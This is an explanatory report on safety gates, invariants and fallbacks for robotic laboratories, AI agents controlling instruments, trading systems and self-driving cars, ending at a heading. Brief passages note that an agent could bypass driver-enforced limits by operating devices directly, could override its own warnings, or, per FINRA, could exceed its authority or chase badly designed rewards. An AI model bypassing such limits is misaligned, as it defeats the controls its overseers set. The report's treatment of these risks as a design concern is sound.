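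A disturbance bound for a new recipe can't be trusted until someone has tested for unwanted reactions at temperatures well beyond those the plant intends to use. Laboratories can safely run these tests because they use amounts small enough for the equipment to contain a runaway reaction. Using small test cells, the CSB found the reaction that T2 had missed. One of T2's consultants had recommended a formal hazard study, which the board thinks would probably have led to such tests. Tests can't cover every possible contaminant and mistake, so the plant also needs a relief system sized for the worst reaction they reveal.

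## Robotic laboratories: rules for known equipment and unknown chemistry

A gate suits a chemical plant that has run one recipe for years, but research laboratories exist to try new ones. Their equipment is more predictable than their chemistry. A robot arm moves the same way whatever is in the vial it carries, and it can usually wait a few seconds while a gate checks the next command. A laboratory can therefore have good rules for its machines even if its rules for chemical reactions are poor.

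In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out an experiment, instruments measure the result, and software uses that result to choose the next experiment. One such laboratory, A-Lab, tried to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted and made 41 of them in 17 days of continuous running, according to *UniLabOS* (2025), which presents an operating system for self-driving laboratories.

### AI agents and the Model Hardware Standard

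Language models now operate laboratory instruments. On 27 August 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way for AI agents to control physical devices. Each device has a driver that translates simple commands, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature", into the device's own language. People add a description of the device to the driver in ordinary words, including facts that may not be clear from its code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver produces a reference file for the agent, which lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and, in Anthropic's words, "what safety limits will be enforced". TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a manufacturer limiting the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm.

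A limit that the driver enforces is a simple gate. It should also cover the scripts that agents write to run devices faster than they can reason, because those scripts are chains of driver commands. An agent might bypass the limit by reaching the device without the driver. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the early projects by the technology company noze, describes a pilot at Carnegie Mellon University in which one instrument had only on-screen controls and the robot arm received its commands through files in a folder. An agent with ordinary access to those computers could perhaps operate both directly.

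The Carnegie Mellon team also tested the safeguards with six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. Even if the six were a random sample of faults, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the system catches at least 61% of them. All six were equipment faults, so the test did not cover chemical reactions.

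In other pilots, the agents worked alone for long periods. At the quantum computing company QuEra, Anthropic's AI model Claude spent a night improving a script that returns a laser to its exact frequency. The finished script, running without an agent, succeeded in 695 of 700 trials. This is a promising way to use AI around delicate equipment, because engineers can read and test a fixed script before they rely on it.

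It is too early to say how strong the drivers' limits are. On 29 August, noze found that Anthropic had not yet published the specification or a written security model. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, and a file limiting an arm's speed may count as one, according to TNW. In high-risk categories, the file's makers could no longer rely on their own declaration that it meets the rules.

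### RABIT: conditions before and after each command

The Hein Lab, a chemistry group at the University of British Columbia, runs experiments with a robot arm and five devices: a machine that doses solids, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate. Students program them in Python, and small mistakes can be expensive. A programmer broke the dosing machine's glass door by forgetting the line of code that opens it.

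Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024), in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, describe a gate for this laboratory. Each kind of command has preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. RABIT intercepts every command and goes through four steps:

1. It compares the preconditions with the current state and stops the experiment if any of them fails.
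2. If the command moves the arm and a simulator is available, it checks the whole path for collisions.
3. It works out the state that the postconditions predict, then lets the command run.
4. It asks the devices for their actual state. If this differs from the prediction, it assumes that a device has malfunctioned and stops the experiment.

Two of RABIT's rules are that the arm cannot enter a device whose door is closed and that a door cannot close while the arm is inside. Rules like these can define an invariant set using yes-or-no facts.

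| Door | Arm | What the two rules block |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Outside | Nothing |
| Open | Inside | Closing the door |
| Closed | Outside | Moving the arm in |

The fourth combination, a closed door with the arm inside, is the accident. No permitted command leads to it from the other three, so by induction it never happens, however long the program runs. Doing nothing leaves each of the three permitted states unchanged, so there is always a safe action. The proof assumes that the devices report their state correctly and that nobody moves the door or the arm by hand.

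RABIT has 11 general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab, such as requiring solids to be added to a container before liquids. Checking a command takes about 0.03 seconds. With the simulator, it takes about two seconds, mostly because of the graphical display.

To test RABIT, the team built a cheap copy of the laboratory with two low-cost arms and mock-up devices, some of them cardboard. A colleague played the part of a careless programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to the experiment scripts. RABIT caught 8 of them at first, 12 after the team modified it, and 13 with the simulator. It raised no false alarms. The 12 included all six faults that could have broken expensive equipment. But the team modified RABIT after seeing which faults it missed, so the first figure is a better indication of how well it would catch new faults. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating any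 of these rates as an estimate of performance in practice.

Most of the misses came from gaps in what RABIT could measure or model. The gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored it, so when a script left out the command to pick up a vial, the experiment continued without the vial. In another case, a vial held by the arm hit the platform before any alarm because the model didn't account for the added length. The team fixed that by including the held object in the arm's dimensions. One arm silently skipped a move it couldn't compute, which could have made it hit an obstacle on the way to its next position. The simulator caught this fault.

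The two arms also collided with each other. Each used its own coordinate system, and converting both to a shared one left an average error of 3 centimetres. The team therefore stopped trying to calculate the distance between the arms, and instead either parked one arm while the other moved or divided the space with a software wall. Both rules reduce flexibility, but neither requires knowing precisely where one arm is relative to the other.

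Someone also has to describe the laboratory to RABIT correctly. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours entering the details of the equipment, and debugging them took about four more. One mistake was a minus sign in a location that should have been positive. RABIT also models every device as a box, although a centrifuge is closer to a hemisphere. It does not account for people nearby. Sensors could help with this, but another laboratory at the university had stopped using its safety sensors because they might malfunction or raise false alarms.

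### LabGuard: turning written rules into checks

Much of a laboratory's safety knowledge is in manuals written for people. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate such rules into run-time checks. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, becomes a structured record of the type of hazard, the two substances, the actions concerned (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check, the severity and the response (here, blocking the action). Ordinary software then turns the record into a check. No language model runs while the robot is working, so people can inspect the translation beforehand.

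The team tested these checks on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe and 30 safe.

| Where the rules came from | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 7 | 1 |
| Simple text matching | 34 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |
| Correct translations, checked by people | 54 | 4 |

Under the scoring, even the unguarded case gets credit for a few catches. The gap between 41 and 54 comes from translation errors, which a better model or a careful reader could remove. Better translation could not have caught the other 16 scenarios, because they needed kinds of check that LabGuard didn't have, such as tracking the heat from an exothermic reaction.

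Even 54 out of 70 may be too high, because the researchers wrote the scenarios, and any hazard they didn't think of is missing from both numbers. A gate can enforce all its rules perfectly and still allow an accident that no rule describes. Adding rules reduces the number of possible accidents like this, but nobody can measure how many remain.

The paper's headline result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% in simulated laboratories, with a guard present in both cases. A language model without special training translated the rules for the first figure, and LabGuard's best translator did so for the second, so the fall measures the value of better translation. The rise from 7 to 41 scenarios in the table is closer to the value of having a guard at all. On rules from a source it had not trained on, the best translator reproduced the exact condition only 23% of the time, so a person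 should review each record before a gate relies on it.

Yang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation. In a pouring task they designed to provoke accidents, the full LabGuard system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. A gate with a correct model and an invariant set would have cut them to zero. LabGuard uses margins similar to barrier functions to keep the robot's joints within their limits, but Yang and colleagues claim no barrier-function guarantee for these margins.

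### Safe-SDL: barrier functions without a hardware test

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes something closer to a full gate. People first define the conditions in which the laboratory may operate, for example that the pressure in a vessel stays below 80% of its rated bursting pressure. Barrier functions then adjust the AI's commands only as much as needed to keep the laboratory within those conditions. For each operation, the system also locks the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the simulated result against the limits, carries out the operation and confirms the outcome, in that order. If any step fails, the system aborts and does not retry until someone has looked for the cause.

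For a reactor with a maximum temperature T_max, the barrier function is T_max − T, and the gate requires

(heat from the reaction − heat removed) / heat capacity ≤ γ(T_max − T),

where γ sets how quickly the reactor may use up its margin. Take a flask of 100 grams of organic liquid, which needs about 200 joules to warm by one degree. If T_max is 100°C and γ is 0.1 per minute, the flask may warm by at most 2 degrees a minute at 80°C. That is a net 6.7 watts. If the cooling can remove 20 watts, the gate can tolerate a reaction that releases up to about 27 watts. At 100°C it can tolerate only 20.

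Applying this test requires knowing how much heat the mixture releases at each temperature. This is the most important number in the formula, and chemists can measure it for a well-studied reaction, but it is missing for a reaction that nobody has run. *Safe-SDL* accepts that new reactions may need conservative assumptions until experiments support a better model, but it does not show how to tell whether an assumption is conservative enough.

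*Safe-SDL* reports no hardware test of its own and leaves deployment results to future versions. Its main example is a timeline in which an AI plans to add all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300°C, the gate rejects the plan, and the AI adds the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes instead. The paper calls this a documented intervention and credits the UniLabOS platform, but doesn't name the reaction or give the date.

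*UniLabOS* reports four demonstrations on real equipment: a liquid-handling station, a synthesis that yielded 5.3 grams of product, a battery-electrolyte facility and a water-electrolysis rig. The platform's safeguards include checking volumes and collision paths before a command runs, and recording a transfer only after the device confirms it. These safeguards are useful for handling materials, but they provide no evidence that a gate can contain a reaction, and none of the demonstrations involved intercepting a runaway reaction.

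### What a laboratory gate can certify

Rules about doors and occupancy are the easiest to certify. A rule that the arm may place a vial only in an empty slot works like the door rule, as long as the gate's record of the slots is accurate. It may not be, because people often put things in the wrong place. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, attributes roughly 80% of its robot-arm errors to misplaced labware. A certified system therefore needs cameras or other sensors to check each slot, because a record of past commands won't show what someone moved by hand.

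The gate can also certify volumes if it tracks how dosing errors add up. Suppose a vial has a capacity of 8.2 millilitres and each 1-millilitre dose can be up to 0.05 millilitres too large. After seven doses the vial may contain as much as 7.35 millilitres, and an eighth could bring it to 8.4, so the gate must block the eighth dose. If a scale then shows that the vial contains at most 7.02 millilitres, the eighth dose can bring it to no more than 8.07, and the gate can allow it.

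This depends on the 0.05 being correct. According to noze, when the biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate a protein test, viscous samples formed bubbles, which changed the volume the pipette drew up and interfered with the level sensors. Bubbles can therefore invalidate both the error bound and the measurement meant to check it. A scale would be a better check because it doesn't need to find the surface of the liquid.

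A gate can certify that nobody sets a hotplate above 120°C, because the set-point is a fact about the equipment. The liquid may still get hotter than 120°C, because its temperature also depends on the chemistry, and a reaction may add heat of its own.

Lists of dangerous combinations have a similar limit. LabGuard's compatibility check passes any pair of substances that its registry doesn't list as incompatible, so it treats unknown pairs as safe. A stricter gate would pass only pairs that someone had shown to be safe. But 100 substances form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even before accounting for temperature or concentration. Sodium and diglyme, whose runaway reaction caused the T2 explosion, would have looked compatible in all of T2's laboratory trials because none reached about 199°C, the temperature at which that reaction begins.

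The gate may have the wrong information about what is in the flask. *Safe-SDL* recounts a case in which an AI-directed synthesis made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish the two, and the system continued with the wrong mixture. A compatibility check at that point would have looked up the wrong substance. A second kind of measurement, such as nuclear magnetic resonance, can reduce this risk if it can distinguish the two substances.

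A gate cannot certify the outcome of a reaction that nobody has run, but it can limit the harm a bad outcome would do. *Safe-SDL* suggests capping the total energy that the materials in a laboratory could release, and in a small experiment that cap can be very low. One Hein Lab script limits each dose of solid to 10 milligrams. Ten milligrams of TNT release about 42 joules, enough to warm 10 grams of water by one degree Celsius, although the blast could still shatter a vial. A new mixture might get as hot in a small vial as in a large one, but a shield can contain a small amount much more easily.

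The guarantee would then be that nothing dangerous leaves the enclosure, whatever happens inside it. This would require a limit on the total amount of material within the robot's reach, since a thousand 10-milligram samples add up to 10 grams, and ventilation that can handle the worst gas it could produce. Some toxins and infectious organisms are dangerous in far smaller quantities, so a cap on energy wouldn't be enough in a laboratory that handles them.

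### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is a good fallback for the rules about doors, slots and volumes, because none of these change while everything stays still. RABIT stops the experiment after any violation, as the Hein Lab recommended. But Wattoo and colleagues point out that even a motionless arm can be dangerous, because somebody might bump into it while it is holding a volatile substance. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that teams using industrial robots must define approved exit states for a robot that loses its authorisation to act. In a laboratory, that might mean the arm puts its vial in a ventilated rack before parking.

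A reaction continues after the commands stop. If a gate halted every device halfway through a drop-by-drop addition, it would stop the pump, which helps, but it would also stop the stirrer and the cooling, so the flask could overheat. A better fallback stops the pump and keeps stirring and cooling until the temperature falls. As with the slow-feed reactor in the last section, this works only if little unreacted material has built up, so the gate has to limit the rate of addition from the start.

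*UniLabOS* describes a fallback of this kind on a real electrolysis rig. When dissolved solids in the water reached 1,965 parts per million, a level that threatened the catalyst, the controller switched from a constant current of 1.5 amps to a constant voltage of 1.82 volts. The current fell to about 0.69 amps, and the rig returned to normal once the water had recovered. This fallback protected a catalyst, but the same approach could protect people if engineers had tested the reduced mode for long enough.

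Frequent stops can also delay or ruin experiments. QuEra's agent often waited for human confirmation before steps it judged slightly risky, and some experiments sat paused all night. Such a pause doesn't harm a laser, but it could kill a cell culture. Automata has demonstrated an alternative to waiting for a person. Claude used cameras to diagnose a missing tube rack and prescribed the steps to retrieve it from a centrifuge. The scheduling software then replanned the run, and a camera confirmed the fix. If such recoveries become routine, laboratories will have less reason to loosen a gate that stops experiments too often.

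Recovery steps have to pass the gate like any other commands, because the AI's diagnosis can be wrong. At Genentech, Claude first responded to the bubble errors by retrying in the same well, which stirred up the liquid and made more bubbles. It moved to a clean well only after people explained the cause. A gate's own fallback should therefore be a sequence that people have tested in advance and that works even if the AI has misunderstood what went wrong.

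## Financial trading: limits on orders and limits on losses

A gate on a trading system can guarantee that an AI never holds more than 10,000 shares, but usually not that it never loses more than $100,000. A firm's orders and positions are entries in its own records, so the gate can keep them below a cap without predicting the market. Losses depend on prices as well as positions, and other traders set those prices. A laboratory gate has a similar problem, since it can control its machines better than the reactions they start.

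### Counting every open order

A gate that enforces a limit on shares held must count open orders as well as completed purchases. Suppose an AI may hold at most 10,000 shares of a company. It holds 6,000, has open orders to buy another 3,000, and proposes to buy 2,000 more. If sellers filled every order, the AI would hold 11,000, so a correct gate cuts the proposal to 1,000. A gate that counted only completed purchases would calculate 6,000 + 2,000 = 8,000 and allow the full order.

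Let p be the number of shares held (negative if the AI has sold borrowed shares), b the number in open buy orders, s the number in open sell orders and M the cap. The gate maintains

p + b ≤ M and p − s ≥ −M.

When someone fills a buy order for k shares, p rises by k and b falls by k. The first sum, p + b, stays the same, and the second moves further from its limit. Sell orders work the same way in reverse. The position therefore stays within the cap whatever the sequence or speed in which other traders fill the orders. The AI is always allowed to send no new orders, so these states form an invariant set. The disturbance bound is unusually good because an exchange that works properly can't fill more shares than the AI ordered.

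Open sell orders don't offset open buy orders in these sums, since the market may fill only one side. An order with a pending cancellation request still counts toward the limit until the exchange confirms the cancellation, because the order may fill in the meantime.

In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission required brokers to measure exposure by the orders they enter, not by the trades that result. But it let them discount orders that are unlikely to fill, if a reasonable model supports the discount. Discounting makes sense for a strategy that cancels most of its orders, though the cap is then only as reliable as the model. If an AI has 100 open orders to buy 1,000 shares each, and 5% normally fill, a check that applies this discount counts 5,000 shares. A sudden fall in the price could fill all 100 orders at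 once and leave the AI with 100,000.

An AI that trades on several exchanges needs a single limit across all of them. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a $1,000,000 limit and access to five exchanges. The broker may allow $200,000 at each, but it can't add the unused part of one exchange's limit to another's. This can leave part of the customer's limit unused, but it keeps the total within $1,000,000 even if the checks at the five exchanges share no data.

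### Why a stop order can't guarantee a maximum loss

Suppose a trader buys 10,000 shares at $50 and may lose at most $100,000. The loss reaches that limit at $40, so the trader places a stop order, which instructs the broker to sell once the price falls that far. If the price falls gradually and there are enough buyers, the stop works. If bad news overnight takes the price straight from $45 to $30, nobody is offering $40 when the stop takes effect. The shares sell at $30, and the loss is 10,000 × (50 − 30) = $200,000.

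At $45 the trader had lost $50,000, which was within the limit. But the position was already outside any invariant set that allows for such a jump, like the car two feet from the wall.

A gate could allow for sudden price jumps by permitting fewer shares. To allow for an immediate fall of a third from $50, it would have to cap the purchase at 6,000 shares and start selling some as soon as the price slipped. But nobody can show that a price can't fall by more than a third at once. The only certain limit is that it can't fall below zero. To allow for a fall to zero, the gate must cap the purchase at 2,000 shares, which cost $100,000 in total.

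The most an investor can lose on shares bought without borrowing is the amount paid for them. A short sale has no such limit, because the seller borrows shares, sells them and must later buy them back at whatever they then cost.

| Later price | Result of buying 10,000 shares at $50 | Result of selling 10,000 short at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$500,000 | +$500,000 |
| $30 | −$200,000 | +$200,000 |
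| $100 | +$500,000 | −$500,000 |
| $200 | +$1,500,000 | −$1,500,000 |

A share's price has no upper limit, so a cap on the number of shares sold short can't guarantee a maximum loss unless the cap is zero. Share prices can't fall below zero, because shareholders don't owe the company's debts, but some other prices can. US crude oil futures traded below zero in April 2020.

A put option is a better fallback than a stop order. With a put at $40, the trader can sell at $40 whatever the market price, so the most the trader can lose is $100,000 plus the price of the option. This limit holds even if the price jumps, as long as the option's seller can pay. But the option expires, so the guarantee lasts only as long as the trader can afford to renew it, and renewal is likely to cost most when prices are already swinging.

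### Checks the law requires before an order is sent

Some American brokers used to give customers "unfiltered" access, which let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without the broker checking them. The SEC ended this in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. The checks reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. They also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat an earlier order.

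The second set catches errors that a spending cap would miss. In the SEC's example, someone means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders come to $4,000, so a spending cap would treat them the same, but a check against the market price would block the wrong one.

European rules set similar limits and also require a firm to consider its effect on the market. The EU's MiFID II standards call for price collars, caps on the value and volume of each order, a limit on the number of messages, and a "kill" function that cancels all open orders. Britain's rules derive from the same directive. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup explains that a firm's systems must have appropriate limits, prevent erroneous orders and not contribute to a disorderly market. The firm must also test and monitor those systems. A disorderly market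 is much harder to define with a formula than a cap on shares, because it depends on what everyone else in the market is doing.

None of these rules requires a proof. The American standard is that controls be "reasonably designed", and brokers choose their own thresholds. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, still finds basic gaps in brokers' controls. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that set limits too high for their business, exempted some types of order from price checks, or had no adequate procedure for restoring a limit after temporarily raising it. Others ran several separate checks and never added up the results.

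### Knight Capital: no check on what the router sent

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a software update. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function started.

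Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once these added up to the original. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made it stop, and never retested Power Peg. In response to 212 small customer orders, the server sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

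Knight checked orders before they entered the router but had no adequate check on the orders that came out. The missing check is again the counting rule. For each customer order, the shares already traded plus the shares in open orders must not exceed the number the customer asked for. This check requires no forecast, and it would have worked no matter what had gone wrong inside the router. A gate therefore has to come after the last program that can create an order.

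The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. People had to watch the main monitoring tool, which didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. If an automatic limit had stopped the router at $2 million, and Knight had lost the same proportion of its position, the loss would have been about $140,000.

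Engineers made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

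### Citigroup: $444 billion of orders and a missing total

Citigroup's London business had many more checks when one of its traders made a mistake on 2 May 2022. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for units of an index, each worth over $7,600. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the value of the basket. A price feed was unavailable and the system used a default price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

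| Stage | What it stopped | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | Nothing | 349 orders, $444 billion |
| Hard limits on each order ($2 billion or 200 million shares) | 58 orders, $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Warnings that the trader could override | Nothing | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 orders, $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 orders, $163 billion | 42 orders, $24.6 billion |
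| The trader's own cancellation, after 14 minutes | The rest | $1.4 billion already sold |

The hard limits worked as designed, but they applied to each order separately. A basket of 349 orders, each just under $2 billion, would total almost $700 billion, and every order would pass. A limit on the whole basket would have cancelled all the orders. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but its London desk had none.

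The warnings were easy to dismiss because one window listed 711 of them, showed 18 at a time and let the trader override all the soft ones with a click. An AI could read all 711 in an instant, but it would also be deciding whether to override them, so a limit on an AI has to be one that only someone else can lift.

One of the automatic suspensions was poorly set and stopped only eight orders. It halted trading in a share whose price had moved by 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The monitoring teams also performed poorly. The desk that usually watched for such alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it was trying to find out why the market was falling without realising that its own firm was selling. The Prudential Regulation Authority adds that Citigroup had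 tested its systems one at a time but had not tested the flow of trades across them.

Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. Citigroup has since added a $4 billion limit on London baskets. This would stop a $444 billion mistake, but a mistaken basket of $1.4 billion would still pass. The limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. It can't be much lower than the largest trade the desk legitimately makes, so mistakes smaller than that will generally pass.

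### Proofs about trading software

Counting rules like these are exact enough for a computer to prove that a program follows them. Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich describe doing this in *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (2017), using Imandra, their company's verification tool. They concentrate on the rules that exchanges and private trading venues use to match buyers with sellers, and on the messages that trading systems send each other. One property worth proving is that a venue ranks orders consistently. If order A ranks above B, and B above C, then A has to rank above C, or the venue can't sort its queue. Testing might never try the three orders that break the rule, but a proof covers every combination.

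Proofs of this kind can show that a venue's logic handles orders according to its rules, but not what the price will be afterwards. They also apply only to the verified program. Knight's new code was running on seven of its eight servers, so a proof about that code would not have covered the eighth. A verified gate therefore also needs a check that every machine is running it.

### AI agents with brokerage accounts

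Several American brokers began letting AI agents trade in 2026. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists Public in March, Robinhood in May, and Coinbase and SoFi in June. Robinhood customers connect an outside model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a dedicated account. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can place trades only in that account. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* at first limited the agent to "long equities orders", so it could only buy shares and sell the ones it held.

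Those two restrictions come close to a guarantee. If the account doesn't borrow and the customer doesn't add money, the customer can't lose more than what is in the account, however many trades the agent makes. This holds without a model of prices or of the AI. The guarantee is modest, because the agent could still lose everything in the account, and Robinhood warns that the agent's trading may be hard to stop in real time.

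The guarantee gets weaker as agents gain more powers. Agents gained access to options shortly after the launch, and in July Finder reported that crypto was next. An agent that buys an option can lose only what it paid. An agent that sold an uncovered call, which gives someone else the right to buy shares at a fixed price, could lose an unlimited amount, as a short seller can. The broker therefore has to block such strategies to keep the maximum loss bounded. Robinhood also launched a credit card for agents on the same day as the trading accounts, and a limit on one doesn't cover the other. The agent can also read the customer's other Robinhood accounts, and a cap on losses doesn't keep that information private.

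One of the agent's tools simulates an order and returns warnings, and a separate tool places the order. The warnings are only advice, like Citigroup's pop-up window, because the agent can skip the simulation or ignore its result.

US regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral. It warns that AI agents may exceed their authority or pursue badly designed rewards. It suggests that firms consider ways to restrict agents but doesn't specify any limits. The market access rule applies whether a person or an AI decides to trade, so a broker still has to check an agent's orders before they reach an exchange.

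Responsibility for the agent itself is less clear. Robinhood treats it as a third party's tool and disclaims responsibility for its decisions. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of Congress writing with five colleagues, asked the SEC whether this changes a broker's duties and whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order size. The SEC then scheduled a public roundtable on "Super Intelligence" and machine-readable data for 9 November. AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the event as a discussion, not a new rule.

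### What one firm's gate can't control

A broker's gate covers only the orders that pass through that broker. A customer with a $1 million limit at each of five brokers can build a $5 million position even if every gate works correctly. To prevent this, someone would have to put one gate between the AI and all its brokers, and make sure the AI couldn't open an account with a sixth broker.

Many small agents can also add up to one large trader. If 10,000 agents each manage $5,000, they control $50 million. Foster and Sherman worry that agents trained on similar data could all make the same trades and amplify market stress. In a small company's shares, a few million dollars of simultaneous selling could move the price a long way, even if every order was tiny and every gate correctly passed it. Electric cars that all stop charging at once pose the same problem. A cap on each agent doesn't limit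 the total, and no broker can count the agents at other firms.

Prices are therefore partly a response to the trader's own orders, not purely an outside disturbance. During Knight's 45 minutes, the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. When Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, an index of continental European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the sale, but the sale very likely contributed to it.

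This matters most for the fallback. Suppose the price in the earlier example, with 10,000 shares and a stop at $40, falls gradually instead of jumping. If other traders want 2,000 shares at $40, 3,000 at $39 and 5,000 at $37, the sale raises $382,000. The loss is $118,000, which exceeds the limit because the sale itself lowers the price. If other traders have placed stops slightly lower, the sale can trigger those too, much as each power plant that disconnected in Spain raised the voltage and caused others to disconnect. Selling more slowly affects the price less but leaves the trader exposed for longer.

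Stopping is a good fallback for a cap on orders, but it leaves the existing position in place. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions. Blocking an order can also create a new risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an incident in May 2018 in which a client was moving 3.5 million shares from another bank to Citigroup, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its €20 million limit. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase in time but noticed the rejected sale too late. The one-sided purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A gate has to treat such a pair of orders as one action, and even then the exchange may fill only one of them.

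A saver can avoid most of these problems by giving an AI only as much money as they can afford to lose. This doesn't work for a bank, because it holds large positions that are meant to offset each other, and a gate based on the worst price for each position separately would block most of its business. Banks instead limit their losses using estimates of how far prices are likely to move and how closely they will move together. Those limits are useful, but they depend on market forecasts, so they can't support an indefinite guarantee.

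## Road vehicles: safe distances that depend on other drivers

A car's safety depends on other drivers much as a portfolio's depends on other traders, but drivers' behaviour is easier to bound. A share price can jump past any limit overnight, whereas the car in front can usually slow down only as fast as its brakes and tyres allow, so engineers can calculate a following distance that leaves room to stop. But a car that allowed for everything other drivers could physically do could hardly drive at all, so its safety rules have to assume that other people drive reasonably.

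### The following distance

The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed them at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and published them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

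The first rule becomes a minimum gap. In the worst case the front car, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at a rate B. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond and may be accelerating at a rate a in the meantime. It then brakes at a rate b. To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

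Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The gap must be at least 30 + 1.5 + 136.125 − 56.25 = 111.375 metres.

| Assumptions | Gap needed (metres) |
|---|---|
| As above | 111 |
| Leader can brake at 10 m/s² | 123 |
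| Leader can stop instantly | 168 |
| Response takes 0.3 seconds, with acceleration of at most 2 m/s² | 70 |

The last row uses example values from the literature, as given in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022). A computer that responds quickly can follow much more closely.

If a car follows at 111 metres and the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the proof no longer applies. A follower that braked at exactly 4 m/s² would hit the leader at about 34 km/h. Braking at 4.4 m/s² would prevent this, and most cars can brake much harder than that on a dry road. The formula leaves some margin because its fallback is comfortable braking rather than an emergency stop.

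### The duty to brake

Under RSS, the situation is dangerous when the gap falls below d, and the rear car must respond. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not move off while the situation is still dangerous.

The proof is by induction. The car starts from a safe situation, and it can't hit the leader without first passing through a dangerous one, because the gap has to fall below d before it reaches zero. The duty to brake begins when the gap falls below d, and the formula guarantees that the car will either regain a safe gap or stop without touching the leader. It sets off again only from a safe situation, so the same argument applies every time the gap falls below d. The invariant set contains all states with a safe gap and the states the car passes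 through while it brakes.

A computer has checked part of this argument. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel, then uses the proof to derive monitors for testing simulated cars.

RSS analyzes traffic as pairs of cars. Each nearby car puts a separate limit on acceleration, and the strictest limit applies. These limits never conflict on an ordinary multi-lane road. They could conflict if RSS also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, since the car might have to brake for the vehicle in front at the same time. RSS avoids this by making the rear driver responsible, so the proof doesn't protect a car from being hit from behind by someone who ignores the rules.

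### A guarantee about causing collisions

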